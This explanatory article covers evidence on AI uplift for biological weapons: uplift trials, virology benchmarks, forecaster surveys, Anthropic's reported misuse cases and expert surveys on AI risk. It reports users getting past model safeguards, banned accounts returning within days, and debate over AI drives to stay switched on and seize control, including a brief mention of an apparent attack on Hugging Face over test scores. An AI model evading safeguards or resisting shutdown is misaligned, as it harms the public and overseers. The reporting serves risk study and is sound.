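*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) argues that AI companies and their advisers focus too much on a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus. Rebecca Hersman used to direct the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson works on biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They want more attention on governments and organised groups, and on chemical weapons, explosives and germs that do not spread from person to person. A company that tests whether its model helps with viruses learns little about whether it helps with nerve gas, because the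 technical steps differ.

They do take the pandemic danger seriously. In 2023, they write, the scientist and former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande carried a dozen test tubes into a government building next to the White House to brief officials. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if someone assembled them properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe. His demonstration showed that a specialist could get the instructions and the materials, but it left out the assembly, which Callahan and Inglesby thought would stop most people.

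Richard Moulange, who worked on AI policy at the same think tank as Nelson, thinks AI helps people of middling skill the most. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in January 2026, he argued that beginners will mostly fail even with good advice, while the best-equipped state laboratories need little advice. Someone with a doctorate in one relevant field may lack only a few things that AI can supply. His example was Bruce Ivins, a government anthrax expert. Investigators blamed Ivins for the deadly anthrax letters of 2001, but the case never went to trial.

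The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that governments may gain less from AI in relative terms because they can already do so much, but that even a modest improvement could matter more when a government has specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories.

Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, told Axios in *A convergence of biological risks* that he most fears "an accidental release from a deliberate program". He accepts that there are many barriers to making a weapon, but asks how likely it is that nobody will succeed in the next five years, given how many people now work in the field. Jha has long experience of the subject and also a commercial interest in it, having since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience,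 stressed in the same article that this kind of biology still takes a lot of manual work, including physical checks that AI cannot skip.

Some public-health specialists still consider viruses that spill over from animals the main pandemic worry. One is Jay Varma, an epidemiologist who has led outbreak responses in Asia, Africa and the United States. But he also writes in *AI can be a transformative health tool. It can also cause harm* that AI is developing so fast that his assessment is "changing daily", and that an engineered pathogen could be far worse than COVID-19. When he wrote this, in February 2026, his greatest concern about AI was the effect of companion chatbots on mental health and suicide.

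Varma and Moulange disagree less than they seem to. Nature is the likelier source of the next pandemic, because natural outbreaks happen often and nobody is known to have caused a pandemic deliberately. Moulange's point is about the worst case. He rejects the saying that "nature is the world's worst bioterrorist" because engineers in other fields regularly make things, such as stronger materials, that outperform anything in nature.

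### AI against virologists

For years the usual reply to fears about AI and biology was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a job rather than reading about it. In 2025 researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and other organisations published the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how much of this knowledge AI had. It has 279 questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material.

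A typical question describes an experiment, often with a photograph, and lists several statements about it. To score, a person or model must pick every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Virologists answering questions in their own specialties scored about 22 percent, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 45 percent, according to Moulange. Teams of virologists reached about 40 percent. METR (2026) reports that o3 beat 94 percent of the individual virologists.

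Moulange said the virologists' score meant that they could not do four out of five things in their own area of expertise. That is too harsh, because the marking is all or nothing. If a virologist judges each statement correctly 80 percent of the time and the mistakes are independent, they will get every statement right in a six-statement question only about 26 percent of the time. The comparison with o3 is still fair, since the model faced the same marking.

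Other scores on the test are hard to compare with these. For example, the AI company Reflection left out the 172 questions that need images when it tested its Beam model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reading a photograph of a failed experiment is a large part of the skill the test was meant to measure.

### Beginners on paper

A test of AI alone does not show how much it helps a person. Alexander Titus told senators in December 2023 that he knew of nobody who had compared AI's help with that of information already on the internet. Two groups published such comparisons within weeks, and neither found a statistically significant difference.

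In RAND's experiment, which was under way when Jeff Alstott testified that September, teams with AI wrote attack plans that were no more workable, on average, than those of teams with only the internet. The models they used often refused to help. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of them a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse such requests. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with the model averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students averaged 0.25 points higher, but differences of that size could have been due to chance.

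Trials with newer models have mostly found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight sets of tests, including the virology one, to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either only with AI or only without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

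With AI, the beginners were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question, so some of the beginners' advantage may have come from having more time. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed, despite the models' safeguards.

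The AI models often did better alone than when beginners used them. The beginners presumably ignored good answers, asked poor questions or led a model to change a correct answer. Beginners who learned to trust the models more might score even higher on such tests, but they would also be more likely to follow the models' mistakes.

The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar effect on a task closer to the actual danger. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus when they had AI as when they had only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute checked in a laboratory whether such plans were feasible.

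In November 2026, however, Reflection reported that a small paper-based trial of Beam found no material uplift for novices. This is weak evidence against the larger results, because small trials can easily miss a moderate effect and this one tested only one company's model.

### Beginners in a laboratory

The largest public trial with real laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in summer 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

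The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques. They worked on five harmless tasks that resemble parts of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

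Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). The difference is one person, so the trial gives no reason to think AI made the beginners worse. It also cannot rule out that AI helped a good deal. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

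Other measures hint at a modest benefit:

- In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded and 55.3 percent of the internet group. The gap just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended nearly every session.
- When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them.
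- Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4 times. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI did harm, to 2.62.

The pooled estimate needs some caution because the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. They had registered the main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, provided part of the funding and had one representative on the advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design.

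The AI Security Institute's laboratory results sound more worrying. Transformer quotes the institute saying that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI, and reports that the models were much more helpful than experts with doctorates at working out why an experiment had failed. Some novices in the Active Site trial also succeeded at hard tasks with AI, but others did so without it. Uplift is the difference in performance between novices with AI and novices without it, which can vary a great deal with the task.

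### Why a high score may not help a beginner

People who write test questions do part of the troubleshooting themselves by describing the failed experiment in the right technical terms and including the details that matter. A beginner at a bench may not notice the failure, or may photograph the wrong thing and leave out the temperature. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture.

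Beginners also struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one. In a task analysing DNA sequences, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A trained biologist might have caught such errors before ordering anything.

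Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one. Over the weeks, people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

These obstacles may not be permanent. The models in the trial are well over a year old, and people are getting more practice at using AI. A headset that tracked someone's hands and corrected their movements would supply much of what the participants got from YouTube. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

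In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack would be. The organisers supplied a stocked laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying out one project from start to finish. Their work was also legal, and they could do it without fear of discovery.

### Trained biologists

If Moulange is right about who benefits most, beginners are the wrong people to test. He pointed to a series of Anthropic's paper-based trials with biologists who had doctorates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them little uplift, Claude Opus 4 gave them more, and Claude Opus 4.5 came close to the level Anthropic had set in advance as critical.

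The biologists who used Opus 4.5 scored about twice as high as those who had only the internet, but they still made mistakes that would have caused a real attempt to fail. In a small trial of a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with the model earned 64 percent of the available marks, compared with 37 percent for those without it. Graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

These are Anthropic's tests of its own products. The company has a commercial reason to find its models safe enough to sell, and it also benefits from a reputation for impressive models and careful testing. The direction of the results is plausible, since experienced software engineers also tend to get more out of AI than people who cannot program.

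Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its 2025 models, including Opus 4, were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user carry out dangerous research. That seems to contradict Moulange, who called the uplift from Opus 4 meaningful, but he and Anthropic may mean different things by the word. A model can raise a biologist's marks on a written exercise without greatly improving what the biologist can do in a laboratory.

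Anthropic no longer gives the same assurance about its newest models. It says the evidence is now uncertain, and it has restricted a wide range of biology questions on Claude Fable 5 as a precaution. A trial like Active Site's, but with trained biologists, would reduce that uncertainty, but it would be harder to run because experts cost more, have less time and differ more in what they already know.

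### The Stanford viruses

In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. Many people heard of these viruses only when the researchers formally published the work in August 2026.

The viruses attack *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Such viruses interest doctors because they can kill bacteria that antibiotics no longer stop.

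The researchers used a model called Evo 2, which learned to predict the next letter of a genetic sequence, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. They trained it further on about 15,000 bacteriophage genomes, then gave it the opening of a known genome and had it generate the rest. They made around 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. The most unusual differed by about 7 percent from anything known in nature, according to Moulange, and some outperformed natural viruses of the same family.

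This is evidence that AI can do more than copy existing genomes. A virus's genes have to work together, so a model that writes a whole working genome has learned something about how they fit. Moulange called it the first time AI had designed a novel, working genome, though he added that it was a "very narrow subdomain of biology".

It is much weaker evidence about pandemics. Bacteriophages like these have some of the smallest genomes known, and a laboratory can grow *E. coli* overnight, so the researchers could try hundreds of designs and keep the few that worked. Nobody can quickly and safely test hundreds of viruses for whether they spread between people. A model also needs examples to learn from, and Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from its original training data.

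### What the forecasters expect

To turn test results into an estimate of danger, someone has to judge how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed and how far the disease would spread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, to make these judgements. Williams, Righetti and colleagues published the study in July 2025 as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

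The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* defines a catastrophe as a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of one in 2028 at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent assuming that AI could match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

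These annual risks add up over time. If the risk is 1.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in five years is about 7.3 percent, because the chance of avoiding one in all five is 0.985 to the fifth power, or about 92.7 percent. At 0.3 percent a year, the five-year risk is about 1.5 percent. Both calculations assume that the annual risk stays constant, which is unlikely when AI and the defences against misuse are both changing.

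Most participants thought AI would not match the best team until after 2030, but o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' conditional forecast therefore raises the estimate for 2028 from 0.3 to 1.5 percent.

Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, the institute surveyed a second group of forecasters, made up of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, even though the threshold was slightly easier to meet because an outbreak that did a trillion dollars of damage also counted. The panel was different, and some of its members may not have known about o3's score. The forecasters may also have thought passing the test mattered less once it had happened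 and no epidemic had followed.

Estimates also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the second group put the chance at 0.005 percent or lower, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or higher, which is at least 200 times as high. The definition included accidental leaks as well as deliberate releases, so someone who thought terrorists would never succeed could still give a fairly high estimate.

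The same people predicted how the Active Site trial would turn out, and most of them expected too much of the beginners. The median forecasts of how many would complete the core tasks were:

| Group | With internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, although people who work in laboratories might be expected to know best how often beginners fail. Perhaps the virologists had forgotten how hard the work was when they started. There were only 17 of them, so the difference between the groups could also be partly due to chance.

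After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They expected 7 percent of novices with AI to complete the tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

If a future trial found that 25 percent of beginners succeeded with AI and only 5 percent without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7 percent. In their view, a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, because an attacker would still have to want to carry out an attack, get the materials and avoid being caught.

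Moulange's own estimate was higher. He put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1 to 2 percent and called this consistent with the institute's work. The experts' forecast of 1.5 percent is close to his, but it was for 2028 and covered every human-caused epidemic above the threshold, including those that didn't involve AI. The experts linked AI to an increase of 1.2 percentage points.

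The institute also looked at safeguards. If AI allowed half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, the experts' median forecast was 1.25 percent a year. It fell to 0.4 percent, close to its original level, if AI companies also protected their models against people who try to get around their safety rules and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Most of the experts therefore thought ordinary policy could largely remove the danger, though this leaves open whether governments and companies would carry out both measures well.

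### Anthropic's five cases

Trials and forecasts do not show whether anyone is actually trying to use AI for dangerous biology. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic described five cases from its own records and said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

The first case began in May, when one of the company's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military research institute, would have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. In the second case, a scientist used Claude over several weeks to plan work on bird flu that could have produced a more dangerous strain. The third was a grant application for research on how poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The last two involved research on venoms and toxins, which cannot cause a pandemic.

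Anthropic blocked only some of this work, although news reports described the attempts as blocked. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (Ortutay, 2026), published by the Associated Press, led with that claim. The filter stopped the first request, but the people behind the service that carried it were back within days of losing their accounts, and Claude later helped to edit papers from the same research. In the bird-flu case, the filters limited the scientist to Anthropic's weakest models. Claude drafted the whole poxvirus application in about an hour, and the toxin work went ahead largely unhindered until the company banned the accounts.

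The filters worked as intended in the last three cases. Anthropic designed them mainly to keep beginners away from known weapons of mass killing, and these cases involved advanced research with plausible medical uses. Botulinum toxin, for example, is both a former weapon and a treatment for migraines. A filter strict enough to stop such work would also stop a lot of medical research, so the company now wants to offer its strongest biology tools only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

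The cases are weak evidence of any intention to make weapons. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and that it does not claim they meant harm. They hid their locations, but Anthropic does not sell to the places where they worked, so a scientist there who wanted Claude's help with a cancer drug would have had to do the same. The military institute is a better reason for suspicion, as is the fifth user's instruction to Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports.

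Scientists may help develop biological weapons without intending to. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

The evidence about capability is also limited. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help in the bird-flu case was mostly clerical, such as data analysis and study design. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves an expert time, but does not show that the expert gained any new ability. The company says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat "currently uplifted by Claude". The five cases look much more like what Inglesby feared in 2024: trained scientists in government-backed laboratories using AI to work faster. None involved a beginner or a lone terrorist.

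Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with possible military uses.

All of this comes from Anthropic, which withheld the names of the countries, institutions and most of the organisms. It said that naming the scientists could put them at risk, which is reasonable, but outsiders therefore cannot check whether a biologist would find the projects as troubling as Anthropic did. The company was about to sell shares to the public and had reason to look vigilant, particularly because Jacob Coxon had accused it of recklessness two days earlier. But a company that only wanted to look good would probably have left out how quickly the banned users came back. Anthropic says it gave its findings on the first case to government authorities, who can investigate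 the institute in ways the public cannot.

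## How AI scientists and company leaders rate the same dangers

Like security practitioners, AI experts rank AI-enabled weapons among the greatest dangers. Some of the percentages they give are surprisingly high, partly because the figures cover much more than pandemics and missiles.

### Three rounds with 272 experts

The most detailed recent figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026). It is a Delphi study, which surveys experts in several rounds so they can learn from one another without meeting.

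In September 2025 the experts gave their estimates and could explain them in writing. In October the researchers showed everyone charts of the group's answers and the anonymous comments, and each expert could change their answers. They repeated this in November. Anonymity matters because people in a meeting tend to follow whoever is most senior or most confident. The rounds can clear up misunderstandings, but they can't show how accurate the experts are at predicting events that have never happened.

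The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds. Members needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Among those who named their type of employer, 45 percent worked at universities, about 5 percent in government and 4 percent (nine people) at the companies building the most advanced AI. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the survey of security practitioners, also co-wrote this paper, and many of its authors sat on the panel, so the two studies are not entirely separate.

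Experts estimated harm only for the risks they said they knew about, so 120 people did so for "dangerous capabilities" and 84 for "weapons and cyberattacks". These people know the most about each risk, but some probably chose to study it because it alarmed them.

They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk at reasonable cost.

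| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | about 17% | 9% |

The top two are effectively tied, since each has a margin of error of about five or six percentage points. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a licensing law.

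Each expert on the panel also picked the three risks that worried them most from the list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27 percent of the experts, more than twice the 12.5 percent expected from random picking. Still, nearly three-quarters left it out of their top three.

### What the panel counted as a catastrophe

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Some harms not measured in deaths or dollars also qualified, such as a global collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so a cyberattack as costly as Katrina would meet the threshold even if nobody died.

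At least one panellist answered with financial damage in mind, which is far from what most people picture when they hear "catastrophe". The panellist wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, and compared them to earthquakes, which people prepare for and rebuild after.

The categories are also broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to write malicious software, develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or deploy autonomous weapons. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI's own ability to deceive, hack, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, an AI system working against its makers' goals, or an accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a bioweapon made with AI's help could belong in either category, so adding the two 12 percent figures would count some disasters twice.

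These results cannot be separated into figures for pandemics and weapons seizure. An expert who answered 20 percent might have expected ruinous hacking and no pandemic, or the reverse.

The panel also gave each of the 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with pragmatic measures. Either the experts thought almost any AI problem could become enormous within five years, or many of them considered the threshold for catastrophe easy to reach.

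### The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They received 2,778 replies and released the results in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Unlike the Delphi panel's members, most respondents build or study AI systems and do not specialise in risk.

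Roughly half of the researchers rated 11 worrying scenarios for the next 30 years. Of these, 73 percent said that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, "e.g. engineered viruses", deserved substantial or extreme concern. More said so about false information (86 percent) and the manipulation of public opinion (79 percent). Fewer felt extreme concern about an AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, for example by developing and using powerful weapons. Like the security practitioners, these researchers worried more about misuse than about machines acting for themselves. The question did not separate how likely a scenario was from how bad it would be.

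The results that made headlines were about extinction. Each researcher answered one of three versions of the question, chosen at random:

- The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" had a median of 5 percent.
- The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome had a median of 10 percent.
- The chance that AI advances cause it within the next 100 years had a median of 5 percent.

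Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could end humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a median probability twice as high as those asked about AI advances in general. Different people answered each version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

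Other wording can change the estimates much more. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys at the research group AI Impacts, discusses an earlier study in the group's *FAQ*. Participants saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than those given with the usual wording. Grace doubts that the wording explains the 5 percent, since someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1.

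AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described those results as "coming soon". The 2023 answers date from when AI agents could do far less than they can now.

### Does the survey presuppose doom?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the 20,000 people invited, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some, researchers had to assume that machines will one day do every task better than people, which not every AI researcher expects. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could be used to support alarm.

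He is right about one important question, in which researchers had to assume that such machines will exist before estimating the chance of "extremely bad" long-run effects. Their median answer was 5 percent. A researcher who gave that answer but thought the machines had only an even chance of ever existing would put the overall risk from them at 2.5 percent. But the three extinction questions did not include this assumption, and their median answers were all at least 5 percent.

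Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. This seriously limits what the survey can show about pathogens or weapons, because a researcher who answered 5 percent could have been thinking of an engineered virus, a nuclear war or a slow transfer of power to machines.

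Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether AI researchers take extinction seriously, partly because people had often claimed that nobody in the field did. Grace also defended the sample, pointing out that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95 percent of those who answered any questions reached the end. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5 percent median as everyone else.

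That last result is good evidence that campaigners did not inflate the figure. It also means part of the figure comes from people who had barely considered the question. The completion rate leaves out people like Dietterich, who looked at the questions and answered none. AI Impacts estimates that they made up about 15 percent of those who looked.

Grace does not treat the numbers as reliable forecasts either, and told New Scientist that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" mattered more than the exact percentage, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024). In the same survey, 55% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

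### Why nobody can rank these percentages

Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament that included AI experts and superforecasters. Its results look very different from the Delphi study's.

| Who answered | Event | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable social harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2025 to 2030 | 21.5% or 12% (means) |
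| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No end date | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

The table doesn't show that the Delphi panel is four times as worried as the AI researchers or more than 50 times as worried as the superforecasters.

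The events differ greatly in size. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the death toll that meets the Delphi threshold, and an event can also meet that threshold without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments using a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The same person could believe both the 21.5 percent and 0.35 percent estimates without contradiction.

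The estimates also cover different periods, which makes them harder to compare. Security practitioners estimated the chance of 10 million deaths from AI by 2050. Their question used a higher death toll than the Delphi panel's, which should lower the estimate, but a longer period, which should raise it. It is therefore unclear in advance which estimate should be higher. Converting an estimate from one period to another requires a guess about how the risk changes over time. If the 12 percent for 2025 to 2030 repeated every five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2050 would be about 47 percent (1 minus 0.88 to the fifth power). The biosecurity specialists' 0.3 percent is even harder to compare, because it covered a single year and only epidemics.

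The 21.5 percent forecast assumes that nobody takes new measures. An expert who saw a 50 percent chance of new measures would forecast about 17 percent.

The type of average also affects the comparison. The Delphi figures are means, so comparing them with the AI researchers' median of 5 percent exaggerates the gap. The researchers' mean was 16.2 percent, because some gave much higher answers than the rest. Similarly, if five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 60 percent, the median is 5 percent, but the 60 percent answer raises the mean to 15.6 percent.

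Different groups give different answers to nearly identical questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a self-selected audience at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a question adapted from one that AI researchers had answered with 16.2 percent. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of participants put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from AI that outperforms humans above 10 percent. In Grace's survey, 38 percent of researchers gave 10 percent or more.

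Comparisons are most useful when several groups answer the same question over the same period, as they did in the 2022 tournament. The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and specialists in nuclear and biological risk were in between, at 2 percent. Because the groups were judging the same event, the gap reflects a real disagreement, though the range of uncertainty around the AI experts' median ran from about 0.5 to 10 percent.

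### A tool or an agent?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such gaps. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference. Of the 111 who responded, about two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers.

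The experts' beliefs formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can turn off if it misbehaves. The other expected advanced AI to act more like an agent and to develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. The first group was more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated and to want AGI soon.

This disagreement matters much more for the risk of AI seizing weapons than for engineered pathogens. If AI is only a tool, it cannot seize a missile force against everyone's wishes, but a terrorist could still use it to design a virus.

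Field also found that the least worried experts knew least about the ideas of AI safety. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent of the sample knew it well or fairly well. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the other experts.

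Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But scepticism could equally cause the unfamiliarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers than people who find the worry silly. The handful of safety researchers in the sample could also account for some of the pattern, since they know these terms and worry about these risks as part of their job.

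Experts who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for only about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. The most concerned experts were themselves slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts.

In one experiment, Field had each expert read a randomly chosen passage, either a warning about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and then rate the same statements again. The warnings made no clear difference to their ratings. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, a good explanation might have shifted some opinions, but one short reading is a weak test and the groups were small.

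Experts in both clusters accepted some responsibility. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

### The company leaders' letter

On 4 June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Meta's chief AI officer, signed an open letter to lawmakers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that they had set aside fierce competition to ask for safeguards against a threat their technology had helped create.

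The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped organise and published the letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed", but saw a "real possibility" that AI would help people who want biological weapons overcome the lack of knowledge that has stopped them. They did not estimate how likely this was.

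They asked Congress to make DNA screening mandatory for companies that sell DNA or DNA-making machines, and to require suppliers to keep records. An attacker might split a dangerous sequence into harmless-looking pieces and order them separately, and the records would help investigators trace the pieces afterwards.

People who disagree about much else signed the letter supporting screening. They included Tom Inglesby and Kevin Esvelt, who work on biosecurity, and Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil* and argues that AI is a "normal technology". Christine Wormuth, a former secretary of the army who now runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative, wrote that she signed because screening is "a practical, effective solution". The letter's organisers made agreement easier by stating that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

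The measure would also cost the AI companies very little, since the new duties fall on DNA suppliers. Several suppliers signed the letter too, but the large ones mostly screen orders already, and a law would impose the same expense on competitors that don't. Screening can still be a good idea, but these interests make the letter weaker evidence of how much AI leaders would give up to reduce the danger.

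### What they say in private, and who disagrees

A month later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that its journalists privately ask almost every AI leader which AI risk worries them most, and that almost all name a "killer pathogen" that spreads too quickly to stop. Axios gave no names or numbers, so readers cannot tell how many people said this. The risk that worries these leaders most also may not be the one they think most likely. Axios called the scenario plausible but not likely, and acknowledged that some of AI's biggest optimists reject stories of doom.

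Axios cited the Delphi panel's two 12 percent estimates to support the point. Those estimates include costly cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and much else, so they do not show that experts put the chance of an AI-made pandemic at 12 percent.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, is the best-known dissenter among the scientists. Field, citing a 2023 post, reports that LeCun considers the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe effectively zero. LeCun has long argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. People who believe in instrumental convergence answer that a system could do great harm without that urge. July's attack on Hugging Face, apparently about test scores, gave them an example, but it is only weak evidence that AI could defeat every human attempt to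 stop it.

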